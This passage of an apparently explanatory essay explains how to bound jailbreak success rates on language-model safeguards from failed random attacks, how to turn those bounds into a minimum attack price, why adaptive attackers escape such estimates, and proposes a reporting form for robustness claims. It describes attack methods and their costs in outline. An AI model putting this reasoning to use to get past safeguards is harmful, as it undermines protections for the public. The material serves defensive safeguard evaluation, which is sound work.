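By the repeated-try formula, n independent candidates all fail with chance (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence, which is roughly

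p = 3/n.

After 1,000 failures, the success rate is therefore below about 0.3%. This limit is higher if the grader misses some successes. Timm and colleagues' grader missed 23.6% of them. At that rate, a test of 1,000 single answers is equivalent to one with 764 trials, and the limit is 0.39%.

A low success rate can still leave many working attacks. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 random jailbreaks from more than 100 million possible combinations and found none that was universal for the two strongest models. If every combination was equally likely to be drawn, as many as 300,000 of them could still be universal. The 500 attacks their expert built can't lower this limit, because they weren't drawn at random.

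An upper limit on the success rate also gives a lower limit on the price of a successful attack. An attacker who draws from the same pool needs 1/p candidates on average, where p is the success rate, and this is at least n/3 after n candidates have all failed. If each candidate costs $10 to test and 1,000 have failed, a success costs at least about $3,300 on average, a third of what the tester spent. This ratio is the same for any budget, so a developer who wants to claim a price of $1 million on this evidence alone has to spend about $3 million on failed attacks.

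FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 rests on this reasoning and allows for the cost of screening and confirming each candidate. The method starts from each model's own fees, yet the figure is the same for both models and every area, so it is best read as a rough minimum for the average cost. A lucky attacker may spend much less. Someone who gives up after spending a tenth of the average has a 9.5% chance of succeeding before then. If 20 attackers each did that independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 86%.

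None of this applies to an attacker who learns from failures. A lock with six dials has a million combinations. A tester who tries 1,000 at random will almost certainly fail, and can correctly conclude that random guessing takes at least 330 tries on average. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, an attacker who listens needs at most 60. The tester's estimate holds only for random guessing, and Timm and colleagues' minimum price likewise doesn't cover adaptive attacks.

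No similar formula exists for adaptive attacks, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones and nobody can list all the strategies an attacker might use. Nasr and colleagues write that such testing can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How strongly that failure supports a claim of robustness depends on how hard the testers tried, so the claim has to describe their effort in enough detail for a reader to judge it.

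### A form for the claim

The form below covers what a reader needs. The example is invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Access and goal | Paid account on a hosted model, with filters and bans active; useful answers to 75% of harmful cyber requests |
| Cheapest attack tried that worked | A jailbreak written by an expert: 30 hours of work and $400 in fees |
| Budget | Five people for up to 40 hours each; 3,000 random candidates at $10 each, none successful |
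| Testers' skill | Professional red-teamers who had read a full description of the filters |
| Had success levelled off? | No |
| Date | November 2026 |
| Next test | After any change to the model or filters, after any relevant new attack, and within six months |

At the wage assumed earlier, the expert's jailbreak cost about $3,650. The random search cost $30,000 and supports a minimum average cost of about $10,000 per attack by that method. A developer who quoted only the $10,000 figure would be right about random search but would overstate the cost of an attack almost threefold.

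To find out whether success has levelled off, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate rises. Levelling off shows only the limit of one attack method. An attack with eight fixed templates, for example, stops improving after eight tries, however weak the model is. If success is still rising when the budget is spent, the developer can add a forecast. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes using a small test to predict how many attempts are needed to reach a chosen success rate, such as 90%. The method covers repeated sampling, and its tests used a single benchmark and left out the most expensive frontier models, so the form should mark the result as a prediction.

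The date matters because the price of an attack will fall. If the $3,650 price halves every six months and the relevant attackers would pay up to $1,000, the protection lasts about 11 months. A retest within six months leaves time to repair the safeguards, unless someone finds a much cheaper attack first.

The form fits within the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), which set out five steps for developers:

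1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others effective.
3. Gather evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

Access and goal belong to the first step, and the date and next test to the fourth. The other four items make the evidence in the third step easier to judge. The institute accepts several kinds of evidence in that step, including tests on existing collections of requests. Given Nasr and colleagues' results, a developer shouldn't rely on those tests alone. A developer who uses the form still has to carry out the fifth step, which is to estimate the risk from the price and compare it with what is acceptable.

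The institute also wants outsiders to gather or assess the evidence and to review the final justification, which requires access to the system. Carlini and colleagues urge inventors of defences to publish their code and trained models, and note that the researchers who tested the 2018 image defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. A company with good reasons not to publish its filters can still let outside testers work on the deployed system, tell them how the filters work and exempt their accounts from bans. It should then state on the form that the measured price does not include the effect of bans.
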